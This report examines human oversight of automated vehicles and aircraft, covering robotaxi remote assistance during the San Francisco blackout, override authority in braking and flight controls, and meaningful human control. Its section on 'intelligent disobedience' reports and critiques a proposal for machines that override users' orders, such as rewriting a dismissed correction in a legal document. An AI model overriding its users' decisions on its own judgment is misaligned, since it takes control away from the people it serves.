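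The estimate fails badly when something affects the whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars need help at the same moment and 30 people respond, taking one minute per car. The last car waits about 33 minutes and the average car about 16. Yet the formula implies that 30 people can look after 930 cars, so this company would seem to have almost enough staff.

Hiring more people is expensive. With 60 assistants, the last car would still wait about 16 minutes. Answering every car within two minutes would take 500 assistants, most of whom would be idle on a normal day. It would be cheaper to design cars that ask for help less often, or to let one answer apply to many cars. A company can also deal first with a car blocking an ambulance, or run fewer cars. Zoox says it tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

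### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

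SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data for the state regulator listed 1,593 stoppages, while just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some cars must therefore have stopped more than once. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, according to city officials, each of these stops lasted at least two minutes.

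Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. If 800 cars had requested help at once, and all 70 assistants had worked only on those requests at a minute each, the last car would have waited about 11 minutes and might then have reached another unlit traffic light at the next junction.

Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. At a regulatory conference in January, a Waymo representative said this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA puts the number at three or more. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

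The city also had trouble reaching the Waymo staff who could have sorted out the most urgent cases. Its emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the backlog, since the cars could cross dark junctions and Waymo had decided when they should ask before crossing. But the cars' design also matters, because it determines where they wait. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car counts as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. That label is harder to defend for a car that pauses in the middle of a junction.

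Waymo has since changed its procedure so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, and cars no longer need to send a query at each dark signal. One decision by a person then replaces hundreds of separate answers, but if that decision is wrong, hundreds of cars will act on it. The change may also do little in the next emergency if that emergency involves a problem nobody has prepared for.

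### What companies disclose about their remote staff

The letters to Markey and his office's follow-up questions produced the most detailed public account of remote assistance so far:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way network delay | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7 hours 45 minutes |
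| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence rather than a US one, although Waymo trains them in local US road rules. Only Waymo's US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies. The other companies require a US licence, except for a few Motional employees who can't get one because of a disability.

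Training and work schedules also vary. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo's assistants have to pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. May Mobility's trainees practise with real vehicles away from public roads before they help one in traffic. May Mobility also requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against an industry guideline. The audit included checking that Waymo's assistants advise cars rather than drive them.

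None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles ask for help. Motional came closest. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but that share could have fallen without the total falling. Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve most of them without help. Publishing both the number of requests and the number of answers that cars acted on would address that concern better than withholding both.

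Waymo's other published figures are little help in estimating how often its cars get remote assistance. The cars drive over four million miles (6.4 million km) a week, or about 340 miles per hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty. If every assistant constantly answered one request a minute, the cars would get an answer about every six miles. The true rate is presumably much lower.

Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of assistants to cars, how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a judge had already reprimanded the company for withholding the number of stoppages as a trade secret. A fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants suggests about 43 cars per assistant, but not every car is on the road at once, and some assistants may not answer every kind of request.

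The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey regards the differences in network delay as a serious risk, but concedes that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The wait for a company to answer is probably the more important delay. A tenth of a second hardly matters to a stationary car, and the San Francisco cars waited at least two minutes. Rules on how quickly a company must answer during a surge would address that problem more directly than a limit on network delay.

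In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. It also announced a bill that would set standards for network delay and for remote assistants' location and qualifications, and would require companies to report more.

### One pilot with many drones

A queue is more dangerous for drones than for cars because a waiting drone uses up its battery. The power-line drone has only 12 minutes of charge, so it can't hover for the 33 minutes until its pilot is free.

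Experiments suggest that the number of aircraft matters less than what the pilot has to do for each one. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for faults. An autopilot and audible alerts each improved the pilots' performance by reducing interference between the tasks.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested people who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and could redirect them in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16. It also declined when people were busy more than about 70% of the time. If the 70% limit also applied to the robotaxi assistant with 31 cars, they should supervise about 22.

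One person can supervise many more vehicles when a single command covers a group. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a person directing a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots in a military field exercise. Body sensors indicated that the person was overloaded only about 3% of the time. This is encouraging, but the robots shared a mission, and the person didn't have to handle separate requests from each one. The same approach may not work for a delivery company whose drones are all on different errands.

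The ordinary US rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, allow a pilot to fly only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive this limit, and does so for light shows, in which many drones follow a programmed routine. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under these, an operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's flights and flight coordinators would oversee the drones, instead of each drone having its own pilot.

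The European Union regulates drone flights according to their risk. Its standard scenarios, which let operators make certain moderately risky flights without individual permission, limit each pilot to one drone at a time. A company that wants a pilot to supervise several generally has to assess the risks itself and get authorisation from the national aviation authority. The authority can then treat ten drones over farmland differently from ten over a city, but safety depends on how well the company estimates its pilots' workload.

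### What the law asks of remote staff

Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving from a distance and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for instance because a van is blocking its lane, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must then:

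- assess the proposed manoeuvre, and approve it only if it is safe
- switch off the automated driving at once if the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any necessary safety measures
- contact the passengers without delay if the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition

If the radio link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A 2022 ordinance added requirements for the supervisor's technical qualifications. A separate ordinance covers remote driving and took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial.

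The EU's 2022 approval rules for driverless vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to help the vehicle but not to drive it. These rules concern the design of the vehicle, and member states still decide how services may operate on their roads. The European Commission's 2026 amendment goes further for cars that park themselves, requiring their operating manual to define every role needed for safe operation, name the people responsible and explain what to do about unexpected incidents. The manufacturer alone remains responsible for meeting these requirements, even if another company runs the service.

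The amendment also requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to extend their safety management to contractors who help run the vehicles. A company that outsourced remote assistance, as Waymo does in the Philippines, would have to include those contractors.

German law sets no fixed limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise, but some of the supervisor's duties imply one. For example, the supervisor must contact passengers without delay. If a power cut stopped 40 cars at once and each call took a minute, a supervisor working alone would reach the last car after 39 minutes, which is hard to call "without delay".

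## When the machine may overrule the person

A machine can take control from a person without being asked. For example, a car may brake while the driver, who hasn't noticed that the traffic ahead has stopped, is still pressing the accelerator. Whichever of the two has override authority, the person or the machine, the system is designed to follow its commands when they conflict with the other's.

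### Three rules for a disagreement

The simplest rule is that the person always prevails, as with ordinary cruise control, which switches off when the driver brakes. Under the opposite rule, the machine always does. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers leave the brake pedal out of driverless cars that have no manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a passenger could press a pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system.

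Under the third rule, the machine can overrule the person within limits. The designer has to specify the hazard in which it may act, how strongly and for how long it may act, and how a person can cancel the action.

*Governance & Autonomy* (Gharib, Lollini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the authority to monitor a person, to warn them and to control what they do. Its example is an overtaking assistant for two-lane roads. When the driver has a clear view, the assistant has no authority. In fog or on a bend, it monitors and warns the driver. If it calculates that overtaking is unsafe and the driver ignores the warning, it blocks the lane change or brakes.

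This is a conceptual model, and it assumes that the system judges gaps better than the driver. That assumption is riskiest once the car is in the oncoming lane, because the system can also stop the driver from pulling back in if it rates the gap as too small. When the system detects an oncoming vehicle, it makes the car drop back instead, but if it missed that vehicle, it could keep the driver in the vehicle's path.

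A simple calculation shows how sure a machine should be before it overrules somebody. Let p be the probability that the person would otherwise crash, A the harm that the override then prevents, and W the harm that a needless override causes. Overriding reduces the expected harm if

pA > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (A + W)

If a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as a crash, the machine should brake whenever the probability of a crash without intervention is above about 9%. If a needless override is as deadly as the crash, that probability has to be above 50%. A needless override does little harm when the action is weak, brief and easy for a person to cancel.

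### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The US standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires cars to brake for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, cars must stop or slow in time to avoid touching the target.

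Designers have to decide which of the driver's movements cancel automatic braking. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes international vehicle rules, lets a driver override the system at any time through a "conscious action", such as steering or pushing the accelerator to the floor. Pushing the accelerator is an imperfect signal, because a driver who mistakes it for the brake makes the same movement.

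Pressing the brake should not cancel automatic braking, since a driver who brakes gently probably hasn't decided that gentle braking is enough. In some of the US tests, the tester therefore brakes about a second after the warning, too weakly to prevent the crash, and the car must add the missing force.

Switching the system off in advance is another form of override. The US standard forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn off emergency braking, with an exception for law enforcement. Carmakers asked to be allowed such a control, mentioning racetracks, parades and kayaks that overhang the windscreen. Volkswagen submitted data from over 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may switch the system off, showing that they had done so on fewer than 0.005% of more than 12 million trips. NHTSA refused in a reply published in November 2024 under the same title as the standard, because American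 roads and drivers may differ. The data can support either side, because a switch that drivers hardly ever use does little harm but is also little needed.

IIHS estimates that emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes and that the pedestrian version reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

False activations are harder to count. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in a trucking magazine, describes 18 complaints that Freightliner lorries had braked with nothing in the way, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have blamed guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges. But calculating a rate would require the distance driven, and drivers may not report every incident. NHTSA considered requiring cars to record each strong activation but decided against it. Volkswagen had objected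 that judging whether an activation was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store.

Instead, the standard includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both, it may not brake more than 0.25 g harder than the driver does. An extra 0.25 g of braking for one second would slow the car by about 9 km/h. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, but NHTSA replied that such weak braking is difficult to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

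Requiring stronger protection can also increase false braking. In the hardest test with a moving target, both cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 metres (about half a second) apart, when the one in front brakes. Carmakers argued that a car can pass only by braking earlier, when its prediction of a crash is less certain. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, one of six cars passed all five runs and another passed two.

NHTSA took results like these as proof that carmakers could comply by 2029. In November 2026 it proposed delaying the deadline to 2031, after preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The trouble in low light matters because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The industry's court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February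 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airliners with electronic controls have flight envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. An Airbus A320 in normal operation has hard limits, so the computers prevent it from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 g or stalling, even if the pilot moves the stick as far as it will go. On a Boeing 777 the limits are soft. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can override it by pushing harder.

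Hard limits let a pilot react fully without feeling for the edge of a stall. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain landed it on the Hudson River and everybody survived. US investigators found that these limits had let him pull the stick all the way back at low speed without risk of stalling.

The argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to exceed one to survive. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled into a dive over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load an A320 would allow. The aircraft was damaged but landed, and nobody died. However, hard limits might have kept it from rolling so far.

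Hard limits also depend on correct measurements. In 2008, one of three data units on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down in cruise, injuring at least 110 passengers. Airbus computers drop some protections when they detect that they have lost reliable data, as happened on Air France 447, but the Qantas computers didn't reject the false readings in time.

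### Ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot, as Shapiro describes in *Point of Recovery*.

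Its designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions came last, they accepted some crashes that a more intrusive system might avoid. Pilots need to fly low and dive at targets, so a system that kept interrupting them would be of little use.

Some illustrative numbers show why the system can wait so long. Suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees at 250 m/s. Gravity takes up about 1 g of the 5 g pull, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. The height lost before the jet is level is

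h = (v² / a)(1 − cos 45°) = (250² / 39) × 0.29 ≈ 470 m

The jet also loses 177 metres for every second before the pull begins. A pilot who needs two seconds to react must therefore start reacting at about 820 metres, while software that reacts almost at once can wait until nearly 470. Between those heights, the pilot can no longer react in time, so the system can act without taking away a decision the pilot could still have used.

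In one case, a student pilot blacked out in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from nearly 5 km to under 1,350 metres and was less than four seconds from impact when Auto GCAS, its automatic ground collision avoidance system, pulled it up. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These claims are easier to believe than most estimates of lives saved, because an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground has little chance without the system.

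Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, which is a developer's claim. In testing, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. This shows that the manoeuvre works once started, but not how often the system would start one needlessly in service.

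The limits of these systems differ a good deal:

| System | Hazard | Strongest action | Duration | How a person can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Imminent collision ahead | Full braking | Until the danger passes or the car stops | Steer or floor the accelerator, under UN rules |
| Airbus A320 limits | Stall, overspeed, steep bank, heavy load | Refuses any command beyond the limit | As long as the pilot asks for more | Not with the stick |
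| Boeing 777 limits | Stall, overspeed, steep bank | Pushes back on the controls | As long as the pilot stays beyond the limit | Push harder, or disconnect the flight computers |
| Auto GCAS | Hitting the ground | Roll upright and pull 5 g | Until the jet is on a safe path | Pilot override |

### The 737 MAX and Germanwings 9525

MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, departed from Boeing's tradition of soft limits. It was meant to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. It helped bring down Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. On 24 March 2015, a co-pilot deliberately flew Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, into a mountain in the French Alps. The table is based on the final reports by the Indonesian investigators (2019) and France's BEA (2016).

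| | Lion Air 610 | Germanwings 9525 |
|---|---|---|
| What started the descent | One sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down | The co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet (30 m) |
| Who tried to prevent the crash | Both pilots | The captain, locked outside the cockpit |
| What could have stopped it | Two switches that cut power to the automatic trim | An emergency door code, which someone inside could block |
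| Time available | About 11 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Deaths | 189 | 150 |

MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, over about ten seconds. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches. It did this more than 20 times, and there was no limit on the total movement. Pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural response, didn't switch it off.

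The pilots could have overridden MCAS with the cut-off switches. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had met the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual and had assumed that pilots would correct such a fault within about three seconds.

Knowing about the switches wasn't enough either. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used them after another false sensor reading, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. Power returned to the trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

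On the Germanwings flight, the aircraft followed the commands of the person in the cockpit. The descent stayed within Airbus's hard limits, so the protections didn't intervene. A terrain warning sounded for roughly the last 25 seconds. In Gharib and colleagues' terms, the aircraft had the authority to warn but not to control. After the attacks of September 2001, manufacturers had reinforced cockpit doors so that the people inside would prevail over anyone outside, on the assumption that the danger would come from the cabin.

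The people on the two 737 MAX flights would probably have lived if the pilots had always been able to overrule the machine with a working control they knew about. That rule would not have helped the people on the Germanwings flight. A machine that could always overrule the pilots might have saved them, if it could also steer away from mountains, but it would have left the 737 MAX crews with no defence.

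Fitting airliners with Auto GCAS wouldn't easily solve this. A report for the US FAA concluded that the system can be integrated on small civil aircraft. But an airliner built for 2.5 g has only about 1.5 g left to bend its path upwards. At the same speed and angle as the fighter jet above, it would need about 1,250 metres instead of 470, so the system would have to act earlier, when an alert pilot might still recover. If the system had a cancel control like the F-16's, a pilot who intended to crash could also turn it off. Without one, it might have interfered with the captain's landing on the Hudson.

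### Intelligent disobedience

The systems described so far respond to a few measured dangers. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should also be able to reject an order after considering what the person is trying to achieve. Her model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The machine has a standing goal, such as keeping its user safe.
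2. It works out what the user wants now.
3. It infers how the user plans to get it.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If it does, the machine asks, proposes another plan or, if necessary, overrides the order.

The third step distinguishes the proposal from an emergency brake. The next turn a user asks for might be safe but lead to a crossing the user can't manage. A guide robot that recognises this could suggest another route long before there is any danger. A wrong suggestion would do little harm, so the case for this part of the proposal is strong.

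Overriding a person is harder to defend than refusing a command. A guide dog can safely refuse to cross a road because the pair stay on the pavement, and the handler loses only a few seconds if the dog is mistaken. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also served a standing safety goal and acted against the pilots' commands, but it relied on false sensor data. More elaborate reasoning creates more opportunities for error, because the machine can be wrong about the user's intention as well as the physical situation.

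Some of Mirsky's examples go further than the guide dog. In one, a car exceeds its speed constraints because a passenger is having a medical crisis. That puts other road users at risk for the passenger's benefit, and the car would have to assess both the illness and the road correctly. In another, a grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. A lawyer may have chosen the odd wording on purpose.

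Mirsky accepts that people could misuse a machine's ability to disobey, for instance by tricking it into overriding its own safeguards, and suggests a second layer of protection. People can exploit even a sensible refusal. If a car will never move towards a person, a robber could trap it by standing in front of it.

She also warns that overrides make it harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that people may lose trust in a machine that acts against their intuition, even when it was right. She therefore proposes starting with clearly bounded tasks in settings where person and machine share goals, and leaving ultimate control with the human designers. This is prudent, but it leaves out cases like Germanwings, where the person at the controls did not share the goal of everyone else on board.

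### Conditions for giving the machine the last word

A machine should act only on a hazard that independent measurements confirm, and it should give up its authority when those measurements conflict. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Shutting off is reasonable if the aircraft is safe to fly without the software. A driverless car can't give up its authority in this way and has to rely on its backups.

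The limit should apply to everything the machine does during an event, including repeated actions. The new MCAS acts once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can't move the tail farther than the pilots can counter by pulling the column.

If a person can still avoid the danger, the machine should warn and wait. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because its final manoeuvre is so strong. Where no such manoeuvre exists, as in an airliner or a lorry carrying liquid, the designer has to choose between a system that acts early and often and one that acts too late.

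The movement that cancels the action should be deliberate, and it must work in the situation that a wrong override creates. Testers should therefore try it at full speed, with the false reading still present and with people who haven't been told what to expect. False activations also need counting. A UN rule for lorries and buses, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, includes a warning that false braking must not be so frequent that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

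None of these conditions stops a pilot who intends to crash, because a pilot who can cancel a mistaken override can also cancel a correct one. Requiring a second person is a more practical protection. Within days of the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, although it relaxed the advice the following year. A designer could similarly require two people to switch off terrain protection near the ground. That would have made the Germanwings co-pilot's plan harder, but it would also delay a crew whose software was wrong, and the Lion Air crew had only 11 minutes.

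## What makes human control effective, and who answers when it fails

The Lion Air pilots had two switches that could have stopped MCAS, but nobody had told them the software existed. They lacked "meaningful human control", a term that came from debates about autonomous weapons and that researchers have since applied to vehicles. Most of this research builds on a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

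### Tracking and tracing

The definition starts from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of this process and derive two conditions for control over it.

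The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machine to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, not just to produce good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that had learned to brake for people only at marked crossings might do well in many tests, but it wouldn't be responding to the reason for braking, which is that someone is in the way.

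The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. This person needn't be in control at the moment of an accident. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely but is still responsible, because they chose to drink before driving.

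Tracing fails if different people have the two kinds of understanding. Suppose a car's engineers know that its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, but assume the driver is responsible for braking for them. The driver accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the limit. Ford's BlueCruise came close to this case because the owner's manual didn't specifically mention the limit.

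Meaningful human control also requires deciding whose reasons count. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes four levels of reasons. A driver may have a moral reason to respect traffic regulations, a strategic reason to get home, a tactical reason to overtake and an operational reason to steer a certain way. These can conflict with each other and with other people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car should follow all of society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not a driver's own interpretation of them. A car that won't exceed the speed limit can therefore be under meaningful human control even when its driver wants to go faster.

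The two conditions don't guarantee good behaviour either, because a machine can faithfully serve a bad aim.

### A supervised car and a robotaxi

Suppose a Level 2 car starts to change lanes towards a motorcyclist its software hasn't detected, while the driver has a hand on the wheel. The driver and the motorcyclist both have reason to want the car to stay in its lane, and the law requires it to, but the car doesn't respond to these reasons. Unless the driver notices in time and steers back, the system has failed to track them, despite the hand on the wheel. Tracing may also fail if the driver had no way to know that the software misses motorcycles and the engineers who knew thought dealing with it was the driver's responsibility.

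A robotaxi may meet both conditions without a driver. It would have to give way to cyclists, obey police officers and let ambulances through. The company would need people who know the car's limits, accept responsibility for them and can take the fleet off the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the person in control to be near the machine or to act just before it does. Firlej and Taeihagh call this control indirect because it depends on how far people can trust the system's performance, not on whether an operator can override it.

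People can still control a car from a distance after it is on the road. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) says that designers, regulators and society do this through updates. Waymo's staff, for example, changed how thousands of cars handle power cuts without steering any of them.

People can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. A vehicle that can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still meet the tracking condition if it runs in a separate lane. Driverless metros already rely on this kind of separation.

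The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman towards the kerb failed by following a rule about clearing the road when there was an overwhelming reason to stay still. A robotaxi shouldn't be faulted just for having no driver, but its company has to show that somebody took over the driver's responsibilities.

### Five conditions a tester can check

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why being "in the loop" isn't enough. A person may control one part of a process but not the part that matters, may lack information or options, or may be psychologically unable to respond. *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, turns the theory into four properties that designers can aim for:

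- People define where the system may morally operate, as well as where it technically can, and something keeps it there.
- The person and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The person has the ability and authority to control the outcome.
- The machine's actions lead back to a person who is aware of their responsibility.

For someone who has to intervene while the machine is running, these properties come down to five practical conditions. Each was missing in a case from earlier sections:

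| Condition | What a tester should establish | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person knows the machine's limits and what it is doing now | Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual |
| Time | Even a slow person can notice, decide and act | Two test cars requested a takeover about half a second before leaving their lane |
| Means to act | The control works in the emergency itself | The Ethiopian Airlines crew couldn't turn the trim wheel |
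| Authority | The right person's command prevails | The Germanwings co-pilot could block the captain's door code |
| Bearable workload | The person can cope with the busiest foreseeable moment | Waymo's assistants fell behind during the San Francisco power cut |

A tester can often quantify the time condition. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is heading for a builder's skip. The driver can first see that the car won't avoid the skip when it is 45 metres away, and must swerve by the time it is 20 metres away. That leaves 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in experiments. This driver is therefore likely to be blamed for a crash that most people couldn't have prevented.

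Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another, so averaging the conditions would be a mistake. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, for example, had the knowledge and the authority but not the means.

Calvert describes an attempt to score tracing for automated driving with a cascade model. The model breaks the system into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, then evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. This is useful because it may reveal that nobody scores well. Tracking is harder to score. One approach is to write the relevant people and their reasons into the software's decision-making, which researchers have done for systems built from separate modules. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, respond to human reasons when they drive.

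### Feeling in control

A recent experiment suggests that asking drivers whether they feel in control wouldn't work as a way to certify a car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

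Each driver tried two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel continuously. With traded control, the car gave up steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took it back once the driver had let go for more than a second. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

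George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between these ratings and how people drove, but confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The car didn't adapt to its drivers at all, so any feeling of being understood was mistaken.

In another result that went against the prediction, drivers who felt more in control tended to react later to the failure. Complacency could explain this, but it doesn't fit with the finding that shared control produced both higher ratings for control and faster reactions. Another possible explanation is that drivers who react late have to turn the wheel further, which makes them feel more in control.

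Drivers also felt highly responsible with both kinds of steering. Telling them that they had to intervene seems to have been enough to make them feel this way, whether or not the design helped them do it. A manufacturer could therefore get good responsibility scores just by warning drivers.

The experiment was small, with participants aged 23 to 36 from a university. The researchers had told them that the automation might fail, and it failed every time, so real owners would probably react more slowly. The reaction times are a weak guide to real roads, but the mismatch between how participants felt and how they performed is a good reason to measure both. The results also favour shared steering, which produced faster reactions and left more time before a collision.

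### Is the idea too vague to certify?

Critics have complained for years that meaningful human control is too abstract to apply. Calvert, who wants to make it practical, agrees that the theory doesn't yet give explicit enough guidelines for safety-critical systems, and finds that interpretations of it have diverged. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account before applying it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that tracking isn't value-neutral.

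Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that whether a system tracks the relevant reasons depends on which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how responsive the system must be. For example, two robotaxis might each come up behind a double-parked van on a road with a solid white line. One waits, as the law requires, and the other crosses the line when the road is clear, as most drivers would. Two inspectors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which car tracks the relevant reasons.

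The objection succeeds against a certificate with only the words "under meaningful human control", but it is weaker against one that certifies the five conditions for a named person and task, such as a remote assistant responding to 40 cars after a power cut. Inspectors can measure the assistant's response times but can't decide whether a car should cross the white line. Lawmakers can decide that, as they already do for human drivers.

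### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel at Three Mile Island showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators thought the light meant the valve was closed, but the valve was stuck open. Many accounts then blamed the accident on operator error.

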